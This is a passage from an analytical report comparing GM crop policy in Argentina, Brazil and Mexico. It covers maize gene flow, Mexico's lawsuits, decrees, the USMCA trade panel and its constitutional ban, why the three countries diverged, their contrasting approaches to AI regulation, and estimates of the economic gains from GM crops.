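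The effect depends on the gene, however. Glyphosate tolerance does not help a plant that nobody sprays, so that gene would stay at about the frequency at which it arrived. A Bt gene could help a plant wherever caterpillars are a problem, and farmers who choose seed from the largest ears would then spread it without knowing. If it passed into teosinte, the wild grass might become more of a weed. Ayala-Angulo and colleagues list invasive plants and the loss of genetic diversity among the possible consequences, though their survey did not look for either. The worst plausible case is that maize engineered to produce a drug or an industrial chemical passes that gene into the seed of a staple food. That would be dangerous, and the commission's advisers wanted such maize kept out of Mexico entirely.

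For many Indigenous communities, native maize is an inheritance, and a company's patented gene in that maize injures them in a way toxicologists cannot measure, even if it does nothing to the plant. Opponents of the ban can fairly reply that neighboring farmers who want the new seed have interests too.

Gene flow is hard to undo because farmers choose seed by eye and cannot see the inserted gene. Suppose 1 percent of the plants in a field carry one copy of it, and the farmer saves 40 ears with 300 kernels each, the averages that Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues used. On average, 60 of those 12,000 kernels inherit the gene from the plant that bore the ear and another 60 from pollen, so 1 percent of the next year's plants carry it again. The gene may disappear from one field by chance, but a neighbour's pollen or a gift of seed can bring it back. *New Genes in Traditional Seed Systems* (van Heerwaarden,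 Ortega Del Vecchyo and colleagues, 2012) calls such a system an evolving metapopulation, a set of populations that keep exchanging genes.

In 2004 Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues resampled two of the three localities that had tested positive in 2001, and both tested positive again. They think a new introduction is unlikely because none of the households they sampled reported using seed from outside.

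A single farmer could get rid of the gene by testing plants before they flower or by starting again with clean seed. Testing every plant is not feasible across hundreds of thousands of small farms, and starting again would mean giving up the variety that the policy exists to protect. Frozen samples in seed banks would save much of the diversity but not the farmers' continuing selection. Gene flow in Mexican maize is therefore practically irreversible at national scale. The permanent harm looks small for the events now on the market but could be large for some future ones. The best argument for a ban on planting is that it keeps the choice open, provided that somebody uses the time to find out more.

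### A law, trial plots and a lawsuit

Mexico published its first biosafety law in March 2005. Opponents called it the "Monsanto law" because it replaced a refusal with a route to approval. A company needs separate permits for experimental release, pilot release and commercial planting, and the environment ministry can block each of them. Congress included the precautionary approach in nearly the same words as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It also ordered a special protection regime for maize, and the moratorium lasted until the government wrote one.

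It did so in March 2009. That October the agriculture ministry granted the first permits for experimental plots, in northern states where large irrigated farms mostly plant hybrids. In 2012 seed companies applied to plant about 2.5 million hectares, roughly a third of Mexico's maize area, commercially in Sinaloa and Tamaulipas. The ministry had not decided on the applications when the courts intervened.

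In July 2013, 53 people and 20 organisations brought a class action against the agriculture and environment ministries and the companies. They claimed that GM maize would violate a collective right, held by present and future generations, to the diversity of native maize. On 17 September a federal judge, Jaime Eduardo Verdugo, ordered the ministries to stop granting permits while the suit continued. The ministries and companies filed dozens of appeals against the order. One appeal made supervised trials possible again, but not commercial planting, and in October 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the companies' remaining challenges. The Supreme Court took up the suit itself in October 2026, and the case is now in its fourteenth year.

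Judge Verdugo's order lasts until the courts decide the case, and a company could not get it lifted by gathering evidence in the meantime. In Brazil, Judge Prudente had at least named the study that Monsanto would have to produce before it could sell its soybeans. If trials cannot take place in Mexico, nobody is learning much about how GM maize would behave in Mexican conditions.

Even so, the order was obeyed much better than Brazil's, partly because companies put their GM traits into hybrid maize. The grain of a hybrid makes poor seed, with uneven plants and lower yields. Brazilian farmers could multiply smuggled soybeans themselves, but a Mexican farmer who wants the full benefit of GM maize has to smuggle new seed every season. Some people have done so. Ayala-Angulo and colleagues cite illegal planting in the northern state of Chihuahua and suspect that seed crosses the border from Guatemala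 into Chiapas, where they found their highest rates.

### Two decrees and a trade panel

Until 2020, the restrictions applied to planting. On 31 December 2020, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador issued a decree that extended them to food. It required officials to stop authorising GM maize for the Mexican diet and to replace it by the end of January 2024. The decree did not make clear whether "diet" included the yellow maize fed to chickens and pigs, which makes up most of Mexico's maize imports.

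A second decree replaced the first in February 2023. It banned GM maize in dough and tortillas immediately and told officials to phase it out gradually from animal feed and industrial food, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-Mexico Genetically Engineered Corn Dispute* (2024). The immediate ban affected little trade, because Mexican millers make tortillas mostly from white maize, and Mexico grows enough of it. The open-ended instruction on feed threatened far more trade.

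In August 2023 the United States asked for a panel under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the 1994 treaty. The United States did not challenge the ban on planting, so the panel's ruling of 20 December 2024 applies only to maize that people or animals eat.

The treaty lets a government choose how much protection it wants from risks in food. Under Article 9.6.3, however, a restriction must follow international standards or rest on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Other articles require the government to document the assessment, let trading partners comment on it and restrict trade no more than necessary. The panel found that both parts of the decree were health measures covered by these rules, and that Mexico had breached Article 9.6.3 and others. CBAN (2024), a Canadian network critical of GM crops, reproduces the panel's conclusions.

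Mexico therefore had to name a hazard, such as a toxin or a herbicide residue, and estimate how likely it was to harm people who eat as Mexicans do. It had a good argument about exposure, because Mexicans eat several times as much maize as Americans, largely as tortillas made from whole kernels, and an assessment built around an American diet could miss a risk to Mexicans. But Mexico gave the panel reviews of studies that suggested possible harm, without an assessment that used this argument to estimate the risk. Its health regulator, Cofepris, had cleared the same events as food. The decree told Cofepris to organise studies with agencies abroad, so the research would come after the ban. A dossier that Ceccam cites as evidence of harm to health and the environment dates from 2024, a year after the decree.

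Mexico also defended the decree as a way to protect native maize and Indigenous peoples, but the panel rejected the treaty exceptions Mexico invoked on those grounds. The tortilla ban was a weak way to protect native maize. Tortilla mills cook and grind their grain, so it cannot grow into plants that shed pollen. Whole yellow grain sent to rural feed shops is a more likely source of stray genes, but the decree set no date for replacing it.

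IATP, an American institute sympathetic to Mexico's position, objects that the panel found against Mexico on every claim it took up, relied on the American account of most disputed facts and defined trade effects too broadly. The trade objection has some force, since American exporters sold Mexico $4.8 billion of maize from January to October 2024, while the decree was in force, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Panel rules in US’ favour in Mexico trade row over GMO corn* (2024). But Mexico lacked an assessment regardless of whose facts the panel preferred. It could have carried one out between 2020 and 2023, and the Cartagena Protocol, which Mexico has joined and the United States has not, would also have required one.

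The Mexican government replied that it would comply with the panel's ruling, though it disagreed because it considered the measures consistent with public health and the rights of Indigenous peoples. On 5 February 2025 the economy ministry declared that the limits on tortillas, feed and industrial food no longer had any effect.

### "Every other use"

President Claudia Sheinbaum had already sent Congress a replacement on 23 January. Her proposal banned planting but did not restrict imports or consumption, according to a timeline republished by APEDA, India's farm-export agency. Dropping the food restrictions, on which Mexico had lost, allowed her to entrench the planting ban, which nobody had challenged under the treaty. Reforma (2025) counted 19 state legislatures that had ratified the amendment by 13 March, a week after the Senate's vote.

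The Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2025), published on 17 March, amended Articles 4 and 27 of the constitution. Article 4 now describes Mexico as the centre of origin and diversity of maize and requires maize cultivation to be free of genetic modifications made with certain techniques. Article 27 requires the state to support traditional crops grown from native seed on land free of GM maize.

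The next sentence of Article 4 is harder to interpret. It requires every other use of GM maize to be evaluated "in the terms of the legal provisions" so as to be free of threats to biosafety, health and Mexico's biocultural heritage. An importer could read this as changing nothing, since the 2005 law already makes Cofepris evaluate GM food. Reforma's reporter paraphrased it similarly, as evaluation under the laws in force. But the decree also gave Congress 180 days to bring the laws into line with the amendment, which suggests new provisions, and it repealed every lower-ranking rule that conflicts with the new text.

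If the sentence does require something new, it is a strict form of precaution. Nobody can show that a shipload of maize is free of every threat to a country's biocultural heritage, and the text sets no standard for sufficient evidence. The requirement also applies to the feed and food uses that the panel considered. A government that used it to stop imports would face the same question about a missing risk assessment, and "biocultural heritage" would be harder to assess than a toxin. Congress could remove most of the doubt by specifying which agency evaluates, what standard it applies and whether events that Cofepris has already cleared must be evaluated again.

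### Imported but not sown

The treaty came up for review in July 2026. If all three countries had agreed to extend it, it would have run for another sixteen years. Instead it continues until 2036, and the United States wants a review every year, according to *Habrá T-MEC 10 años más; EU quiere revisión anual* (Saldaña, 2026). Economists at the bank BBVA, quoted in Forbes México's *Revisiones anuales del TMEC* (2026), think Washington wants to prolong the uncertainty and use the reviews to win concessions.

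*EU y México debatirán sobre agricultura y energía* (González, 2026) reports that American and Mexican negotiators devoted a round of talks in June to farming and energy. In July Mexico's economy ministry said that Mexico's differences with the United States had shrunk from 54 topics to 14 (Tapia (2026), in *México llevará seis prioridades y 13 reclamos a la revisión del T-MEC*). Notisistema's *EU incluye agenda agropecuaria en revisión del T-MEC con México* reports that American officials put farm issues on their list for the annual review. In October Quintana (2026), in *T-MEC*, noted that Washington's latest notice on the treaty had dropped the one three-country committee that the previous notice had singled out. None of this has changed the ban on planting, but annual reviews give American negotiators a regular occasion to ask what "every other use" means, and give Mexico a reason not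 to define the phrase too strictly.

Mexico therefore forbids its farmers to sow GM maize but imports about 25 million tonnes of maize a year, most of it GM. The centre-of-origin argument concerns living plants rather than food, so the two policies conflict less than they seem to. However, grain sold as food can also be planted. Dyer and colleagues found that almost 3 percent of Mexican farmers had planted grain from Diconsa, a chain of government-run rural shops, and Ayala-Angulo and colleagues report that grain in that network can germinate. The government does not keep GM and conventional grain apart.

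A tonne of maize contains about three million kernels. If farmers planted just one imported kernel in a million, they would sow roughly 75 million a year, enough for some 1,500 hectares at 50,000 plants a hectare, scattered through the places where people save their seed. Mexico has not required imported grain to be milled at the ports, as the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's advisers proposed in 2004. Milling would prevent most of this planting, but feed companies and their customers would have to pay for it.

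## Why the three countries diverged

Officials in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico could read the same studies of GM crops, and their scientific reviewers sometimes agreed. In 1996 Argentina approved Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybean in 81 days. Brazil's commission cleared the same soybean in about three months in 1998, and the two countries' policies diverged only afterwards, when Brazilian opponents went to court. Mexico's agriculture ministry stopped granting permits for GM maize in 1998, although nobody had yet shown that it did any harm there.

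The reasons for the split must therefore lie mostly outside the science. The usual explanations are export customers, trade treaties, the crop itself, the ministry in charge, access to courts, organised opposition and weak seed patents. The three countries differed on most of these, so their effects are hard to separate.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop in dispute | Soybeans | Soybeans | Maize |
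| Main use | Export, largely as animal feed | Export and domestic animal feed | Food and feed at home |
| Who decided | Agriculture secretariat | Commission under the science ministry, which the environment agency fought in court | Agriculture ministry; the environment ministry could block permits from 2005 |
| Court order against the crop | None that stopped planting | From 1998 | From 2013 |
| Growers | Mostly large export farms | Large export farms, with many smaller ones in the south | Mostly farms under five hectares, with large irrigated ones in the north |
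| Seed | Farmers could save it | Farmers saved it; Monsanto later collected fees on the harvest | Farmers save native seed and buy hybrids |

### Customers and treaties

Export dependence explains much of Argentina's policy. Its officials slowed approvals when Europe stopped granting them, and they still hold back seed until a named buyer accepts it. Mexico exports little maize, so a planting ban lost it few foreign customers. But Brazil sold soybeans to the same European and Asian buyers as Argentina, and for several years the two countries had opposite policies on the crop. Foreign buyers seem to have had more effect on how quickly policies changed than on which policy each country first chose. European buyers gave Argentina a reason to delay approving new events, while China's demand for safety documents in 2003 pushed Brazil towards legalising the GM soybeans its farmers were already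 growing.

Yagci points out that a country with millions of hectares of GM crops has an obvious interest in loose international rules, but that this cannot explain why it first allowed the crops. In 2003 Argentina joined the United States and Canada in a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) against Europe's halt on GM approvals, but it had no GM exports to defend when it approved the soybean in 1996.

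The timing suggests that the Cartagena Protocol does not explain the divergence, although Brazil and Mexico joined it and Argentina did not. Mexico stopped granting maize permits four years before it ratified the protocol, and Brazil joined in late 2003, when its government was already granting amnesties for illegal soybeans. WTO rules forbid governments to discriminate against GM goods without scientific evidence of harm, whereas the protocol allows precaution when the evidence is incomplete. Yagci concludes that countries can adopt very different policies under the two sets of rules.

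Another version of the trade argument is that poorer countries copy whichever great power they depend on, the permissive United States or the stricter European Union. *The limits of regulatory convergence* (Falkner and Gupta, 2009) examined this idea in Mexico, China and South Africa. All three governments were under strong foreign influence, but each combined parts of the American and European approaches differently. The dispute between the two powers gave them more room to choose.

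Mexico is a good test of the dependence argument because the United States buys most of its exports and supplies most of its imported maize. If dependence decided policy, Mexican farmers would be planting genetically modified American maize. Falkner and Gupta did their interviews in 2004 and 2005, long before the class action and the constitutional ban, and they did not study Argentina or Brazil. Later events in Mexico partly support them, since the government dropped its food restrictions after the trade panel's ruling but kept the planting ban.

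### The crop itself

Mexico probably resisted much longer because Mexicans domesticated maize and eat it every day, while soybeans came to Argentina and Brazil from Asia and mostly feed animals. Being a crop's centre of origin would not have been enough by itself. Mexico is also the centre of origin of upland cotton, which supplies most of the world's cotton fibre, yet Mexican farmers have grown GM cotton since 1996. In 2011 Ana Wegier and colleagues reported inserted genes in the country's wild cotton, but no national movement formed to defend it. Cotton is not a staple food, it is grown commercially on large northern farms, and few families have kept their own cotton seed for generations.

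Mexico also halted GM soybeans, a crop with no special place in its culture. In 2012 the agriculture ministry allowed Monsanto to plant herbicide-tolerant soybeans commercially on about 253,000 hectares. Maya beekeepers in the Yucatán peninsula sued, partly because European buyers might refuse honey that contained GM pollen. In 2015 the Supreme Court suspended the permit because the government had not consulted Indigenous communities, and officials revoked it two years later. Export customers, organised opposition and access to courts can all account for this case, but attachment to maize cannot.

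A similar contrast exists within Argentina. Its farmers took up GM soybeans within a few seasons, then opposed GM wheat because customers might refuse it. Most of the soybeans went to feed livestock, while the wheat was for bread.

### Ministries and courts

In all three countries, seed companies were close to the people who reviewed their crops. Berger and Carrizo (2016), in *Governance agro-biotecnológica y Justicia Ambiental*, describe farm ministries that favoured production, and advisory commissions where the industry had a strong presence but affected residents and environmental groups had no seat. They support the people fighting the crops, so a seed company would describe the commissions differently. Even if they are right, this closeness cannot explain why the countries diverged, because all three shared it.

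The countries differed in whether another public body could stop officials who wanted to approve genetically modified crops. In Argentina, no other body could stop the agriculture secretariat. In Mexico, the environment ministry gained the power to block permits in 2005. In Brazil, the environment agency, IBAMA, joined the lawsuit against its own government, but a 2005 law took away its power to demand an impact study. Approvals came quickly after Congress also lowered the biosafety commission's voting threshold in 2007.

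That sequence is weaker evidence that the choice of ministry matters than it looks, because the soybean growers who wanted approvals had also pressed Congress for the law. The allocation of power may simply reflect which side already had more influence. Mexico's record is another reason for doubt, because the same agriculture ministry stopped the permits in 1998 and granted new ones in 2009, after the law and the government had changed.

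The dates better support access to courts as an explanation. Brazilian associations have been able to sue on behalf of consumers and the environment since 1985, and the consumer institute IDEC sued within months of the soybean's clearance. Mexico amended its constitution in 2010 to allow class actions, the procedure took effect in 2012, and the maize suit followed in July 2013.

Argentina's opponents also had legal means, since the constitution has let associations go to court over environmental harm since 1994, and judges later restricted spraying near homes. But the soybean's approval took less than three months and attracted little notice. By the time opponents had organised, the crop covered most of the country's soybean land, and a ban would have ruined thousands of farmers. Berger and Carrizo find that judges generally acted late but still suspended or postponed releases or imposed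 procedures. In Mexico the judge acted before any company had a commercial permit. In Brazil smuggled seed arrived about a year before the judge's order, and farmers ignored the order.

### Farmers, patents and opponents

Yagci's study gives the most developed account of the politics. It compares Argentina, Brazil, Turkey and India between 1995 and 2015, using interviews in the first three countries and published research on India. Associations of large farmers usually wanted GM seed and could tolerate the fees. Smaller farmers and domestic seed firms wanted guarantees that the new seed would not leave them worse off. Officials who could not tell how the crops would turn out had to decide whom to believe.

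Yagci calls the alliances of scientists, activists and officials who supplied those accounts "epistemic coalitions". These coalitions combined selected evidence with a story about whom the technology would serve. Those that distrusted GM crops had a good chance of influence where the farmers who wanted the seed were divided. Where those farmers were strong, the coalitions could not stop the crop, but their attacks on the seed companies could help farmers resist patent claims.

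Argentina fits this account well. Its large growers got the soybean, and Monsanto never obtained an Argentine patent on the gene. The company tried to collect by suing European importers of Argentine soymeal, but the EU's highest court ruled against it in 2010. Brazil fits only in part. Its growers were strong enough to defeat the court ban, but Brazil ended up with a stronger patent regime than Argentina despite fiercer opposition to the crops. Yagci reports that Brazilian farmers owe Monsanto a fee on each harvest grown from its seed.

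Yagci did not study Mexico, so it offers a new test of the argument. Mexican growers were divided between irrigated farms in the north that wanted GM maize and a much larger number of small farms that kept their own seed. The opponents won, as Yagci's argument predicts, though one correct prediction could be luck.

Farmers adopted genetically modified soybeans so quickly because weak patents let them replant the seed without paying for the gene again. Weak patents do not explain why Argentine officials approved the crop before any Argentine farmer had grown it for sale. In Mexico, patents added to opposition to genetically modified maize because people feared, among other things, that a company's patented gene would turn up in their family's own maize.

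### What public fear did

There is less evidence about public opinion than the amount of protest would suggest. Yagci judges that the public in the countries he studied tended to oppose GM crops. In Brazil, two-thirds of respondents to a 2001 survey commissioned by Greenpeace wanted planting prohibited. In 2019 and 2020, the Pew Research Center asked people about GM food in 20 countries and territories, including Brazil but not Argentina or Mexico. A median of 48 percent thought it unsafe to eat and 13 percent thought it safe, while many said they did not know enough to judge.

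The wording of a question also affects the answer. Around 2000 the polling firm Environics asked people in more than thirty countries whether crops that needed fewer chemicals were worth the risk, and respondents in poorer countries were generally more favourable than Europeans. For Argentina and Mexico, the more visible evidence of public opinion is marches and lawsuits, which show how strongly some people felt but not how many agreed with them.

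Public opinion does not seem to have driven policy directly in Brazil, since Congress passed a permissive law in 2005 despite public worry about the crops. Opponents had influence through IDEC's lawsuit and through the Workers' Party, which governed Rio Grande do Sul and had promised a national moratorium. The party gave way after it won the presidency and faced a harvest worth over a billion dollars. Public worry had more influence on labeling, which cost soybean growers much less than a ban.

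In Mexico, peasant groups and urban consumers launched a campaign in 2007 under the slogan *Sin maíz no hay país*, "without maize there is no country". Two years later the government granted trial permits anyway. Opponents stopped commercial planting only when a judge accepted their class action. They gained allies in the ministries after Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president in 2018.

Argentine protests were mostly local and mostly about spraying. In September 2013 residents of Malvinas Argentinas, a town near Córdoba, blocked the site where Monsanto was building a large maize-seed plant. A provincial court halted construction the following January, and the company later abandoned the project. National policy on the crops did not change. European fear probably affected that policy more than Argentine fear did. It led Europe to stop approving the crops, and Argentina then delayed its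 own approvals until its customers had given theirs.

So public fear changed policy where it had a channel through a court, a party or a foreign customer. Argentines may also have worried less because much of their soybean crop fed animals in other countries, and there are too few polls to rule this out. Officials should not dismiss the fear as ignorance. Yagci complains that much research on GM politics leaves out patents because they caused little dispute in the rich countries where the technology began. Leaving them out makes farmers' objections in poorer countries look more irrational than they were.

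### How little three cases can prove

Three countries are too few to test seven explanations. If each factor could only be present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the three countries can show at most three of them. A factor could also match the outcomes by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each factor was present in each country, there would be about a 61 percent chance that at least one of the seven matched the countries' strict and permissive outcomes perfectly, so a perfect match proves almost nothing.

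Yagci reduced this problem by comparing pairs of similar countries. Argentina and Brazil both have abundant land and large export farms, so those factors cannot explain their different reactions. But their courts and political parties differ. The two cases were also connected, because Brazil's illegal soybeans came from Argentina's legal ones.

Comparing crops within one country helps more, because the courts and culture vary less. Mexican cotton is evidence against a purely biological explanation, and Mexican soybeans are evidence against one that relies only on maize. A combination of three factors remains plausible: the crop's place in people's lives, the strength of the farmers who wanted it, and whether opponents reached a court before planting became widespread. This explanation is based on the same three countries it is meant to explain, so it needs evidence from elsewhere.

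### The same countries and AI

Another explanation is national habit. On this view, Argentina trusts business, Brazil fights in court and then gives way, and Mexico forbids. If so, the three countries should divide in much the same way over AI.

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wrote in the *Financial Times* that his country would offer AI companies the world's most attractive legal and tax framework, according to ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026). He promised to keep away "the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation", quoted in The News International's *Argentina moves to legalize AI-run ‘non-human corporations’ in world-first proposal* (2026). By November he was trying to attract data centres to Patagonia. Antonelli (2026), in *Argentina oferece isenção de regras e imposto menor para atuar com IA*,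 reports a promise not to regulate AI at all, while Euronews' *Argentina* (2026) describes the offer as light regulation.

The government has also sent Congress a bill to attract new industries, including large AI data centres. It would cut income tax to 15 percent, exempt imports and exports from the first day, and set no environmental requirements (Universidad Austral, 2026, *Mega AI data centers*). Another bill would create "non-human corporations", companies run by AI systems. It would still require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). Deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger used the reasoning of a permissive rule when he told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación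 de sociedades no humanas*).

Most of the investment is still only planned. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* describes the company's agreement with Sur Energy as a letter of intent to explore a data centre. Almost none of the projects planned for Patagonia have broken ground, according to The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*. Milei also needs Congress to approve the tax breaks and the new type of company, whereas ministries could approve GM crops by resolution. In June a different deregulation bill stalled in the Senate, and Ruiz (2026), in *Milei Deregulation Bill Stalls in Argentina Senate*, attributes the delay to Milei's lack of a majority.

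Milei's approach to AI only partly resembles Argentina's crop policy. Every GM event in Argentina goes through environmental, food-safety and market reviews before sale, and Milei proposes nothing comparable for AI. Both policies respond to foreign money, since European customers gave Argentina a reason to be careful with seeds and data-centre investors give it a reason to promise few rules for AI.

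Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, ever since. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and puts heavier duties on high-risk systems. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses could agree (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Chamber did not vote before the October elections. In November the bill was still there, according to Caldero (2026) in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, which adds that the bill would make AI developers pay the owners of copyrighted work.

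Deputies have advanced other technology bills. In June a Chamber committee approved one that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In December the full Chamber voted for special antitrust rules that could apply to five American technology giants, and The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) reports that the Senate will decide next.

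Other Brazilian authorities have acted while Congress waits, much as a judge did over soybeans. The electoral court imposed strict and immediate demands on companies for the 2026 campaign, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In July 2024 the data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, a practice IDEC had also challenged. It lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to changes. Unlike the soybean order, this one reached the company whose practice it banned. But no authority has tried to halt AI as a whole, and Congress may yet pass a stricter law for AI than it did for crops.

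Mexico breaks the pattern because it has no general AI law and no AI ban resembling the one on GM maize. The Senate is considering a bill on which the Mexican Academy of Communication made 58 proposals, and the deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez are preparing another (Quadratín Querétaro, *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA*, 2026). Some legislators also want to amend Article 73 of the constitution, which lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, so that Congress can pass a general AI law that also binds the states. In the opinion article *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México* (2026), Flores Alcántara supports regulation but insists on a sound constitutional basis. Such an amendment would give legislators the power to write rules, whereas the maize amendment took away their power to allow planting.

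A country's approach to GM crops therefore predicts its approach to AI fairly well for Argentina, loosely for Brazil and badly for Mexico. Mexico's case supports the view that its caution was specific to maize, since AI has no comparable place in Mexican farming or food. Even Argentina's match may be due more to Milei than to any national tradition, and his current term ends in December 2027.

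## What planting and not planting cost

After thirty years of harvests, economists can roughly estimate the losses from either mistake a regulator can make. If Mexico was wrong to keep GM maize out of its fields, it lost the extra maize its farmers could have grown. If Argentina and Brazil were wrong to admit GM soybeans, the loss is damage to health, land or later harvests. Economists have measured the harvests far more often than the damage, partly because farmers record what they sell and hardly anyone records the runoff from their fields.

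### What farmers gained

The most widely quoted figures come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), which pooled 147 studies comparing GM soybeans, maize or cotton with conventional varieties on working farms or in field trials. On average, the GM crops yielded 22 percent more, needed 37 percent less pesticide and earned 68 percent more profit, even though the seed cost more.

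Those averages combine two traits that work differently. The ranges in brackets are the 95 percent confidence intervals that Klümper and Qaim give for every figure, and they matter most where they are wide.

| Difference from conventional crop | Bt crops | Herbicide-tolerant crops |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Pesticide quantity | −42% | +2% (−20 to +25) |
| Pesticide cost | −43% | −25% |
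| Profit | +69% | +64% (−25 to +153) |
| Number of profit estimates | 119 | 17 |

The 68 percent is therefore mostly a finding about Bt crops. The soybeans that Argentina and Brazil adopted in the 1990s and 2000s were herbicide-tolerant. The studies of that trait show a modest yield gain and cheaper weed control, because glyphosate costs less than the herbicides it replaced. They show no reduction in the amount of herbicide used, and too few of them measured profit to rule out a loss.

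The method has weaknesses too. Many of the original studies reported neither sample sizes nor variances, so Klümper and Qaim could not give more weight to the more reliable ones. Studies in peer-reviewed journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other studies did. Klümper and Qaim doubt that journals were screening out small effects, and say that including unpublished reports would correct the average anyway. But including those reports cannot account for disappointing trials that nobody wrote up. Industry-funded studies reported yield gains only 1.7 points higher than other studies did, but the margin of error was roughly 10 points either way, so the result cannot rule out a sizable difference.

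### From farms to whole countries

The first farmers to buy GM seed may have been better farmers or had better land, so comparing farms can overstate how much the seed raised yields. Hansen and Wingender (2022), in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, avoided this problem by studying national yields of 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019.

Hansen and Wingender compared yields across crops, across countries, and before and after approval. Good weather or a new farm policy could raise maize yields in a country that approved GM maize, but it would also help the country's wheat and rice, which had no commercial GM varieties, so they measured maize against the other crops. Maize might also have been improving everywhere, so they compared that gap with the same gap in countries that banned GM maize. They then looked at how the difference between the two gaps changed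 after approval.

Before approval, yields of these crops followed the same trend as elsewhere. Ten years after approval, they were about 40 percent higher. Cotton gained most, as its yields grew 4.6 percent a year faster than those of untreated crops, while maize yields grew 2.7 percent faster. Hansen and Wingender found a clear gain for soybeans only after accounting for the crop's spread onto poorer land.

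The yield gains were larger in warm countries, where pests and weeds do more damage, and in poor ones, where farmers have fewer other ways to fight them. In a country like India, approving GM maize could raise national yields by an estimated 64 percent within ten years. In a country with the climate and income of the United States, only cotton yields rose. American farmers still plant the other GM crops because they cut the cost of controlling pests.

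Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM crops produced $39 billion of extra output worldwide in 2019. Without those crops, the world would have needed 3.4 percent more cropland, an area the size of Spain. If every country had lifted its ban ten years earlier, output would have been worth another $69 billion, and African countries would have gained the most relative to their economies.

The $69 billion is probably too high. Hansen and Wingender value the extra crops at existing prices, although 28 percent more maize on the world market would push the price down. They also assume that GM varieties would have suited fields in the banning countries as well as they suited fields elsewhere. The figure covers only output, so any harm to health or rivers would have to be subtracted.

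Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that GM crops raised farm incomes by $384.9 billion over 29 years, or $106 a hectare, with just over half going to developing countries. Brookes works for the consultancy PG Economics, and seed companies helped pay for earlier editions of the estimate. The calculation multiplies results from farm studies by the area planted, so, like those studies, it tends to count gains from the farmer's skill as gains from the seed.

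### How much of Argentina's soy boom came from the gene

*Developing capabilities in the seed industry* (Marin, Stubrin and van Zwanenberg, 2014) argues that conventional breeding benefited Argentine soybean growers more than genetic modification did. Argentina is the usual example of success with GM crops because its soybean harvest soared after 1996, but the inserted gene did not raise yields. It saved growers about $20 a hectare, mainly on herbicide. Yields rose from 2.13 tonnes a hectare in the early 1990s to 2.64 in the late 2000s, and earlier research credited better plant varieties with about 60 percent of such increases and better farming with the rest. Better varieties therefore added about 0.31 tonnes a hectare, worth about $77. By that estimate, conventional breeding supplied roughly 80 percent of what growers gained from better seed.

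The 80 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on the assumed 60 percent. It also describes the end of the period. In the first five seasons, by the same method, breeding was worth about $17 a hectare, less than the gene. Marin and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

The timing gives critics a stronger case against crediting GM seed with no-till sowing and the extra soybean crop after wheat, as supporters do. No-till farming had been spreading in Argentina since 1990, at a rate that hardly changed when the GM seed arrived. Brazilian farmers used it on 60 percent of their cropland by 2004, before GM soybeans were fully legal there. Growing soybeans after wheat expanded fastest between 2003 and 2008, when nearly every Argentine soybean was already GM. The new development in those years was a conventionally bred soybean type that matures about two weeks earlier. Its share of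 the varieties suited to northern Argentina rose from 10 percent in 1997 to 70 percent in 2011.

Demand also mattered. China imported no soybeans in 1995 and now buys about a third of the world's production. Hansen and Wingender found that in countries that approved GM varieties, the soybean area was already growing steeply before approval, and its growth sped up only slightly afterwards. So the gene lowered the cost of a boom that would most likely have happened anyway. Critics who blame the gene for the spread of soybeans and supporters who credit it with the export earnings both overstate its effect.

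### What Mexico gave up

Nobody has published a good estimate of what Mexico's ban on planting GM maize costs. Two rough calculations give an idea.

One estimate starts from yields. Most GM maize is bred for the American Midwest, and companies sell the traits in hybrids, so the likely users are farms that already buy hybrid seed. Mexico's income and climate lie between India's and those of the United States, so a yield gain of 10 to 30 percent on those farms is plausible. If they grow half of the 23.5 million tonnes that Mexico expects to harvest in 2026, they would produce an extra 1.2 to 3.5 million tonnes, worth about $235 million to $700 million at $200 a tonne, before subtracting the extra cost of the seed. The other estimate applies Brookes's $106 a hectare to the 2.5 million hectares on which companies asked to plant GM maize in 2012, and gives $265 million a year.

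Even the highest of these figures would replace only about a seventh of Mexico's maize imports. Small farmers who sow native varieties would have gained little. A Bt gene protects grain from caterpillars, but on dry hillsides lack of rain often limits the harvest more, and farmers would have to give up a saved variety and buy seed. Mexican consumers lost little because imports continued. The cost of the ban falls mainly on the large irrigated farms of the north, and in exchange the country avoids an irreversible spread of inserted genes into native maize.

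Mexico's refusal of new GM cotton varieties may cost growers more, because genetic modification raised yields more in cotton than in other crops. Drought and low prices explain part of the fall in cotton area, so the fall overstates that cost.

### Whether the food was safe

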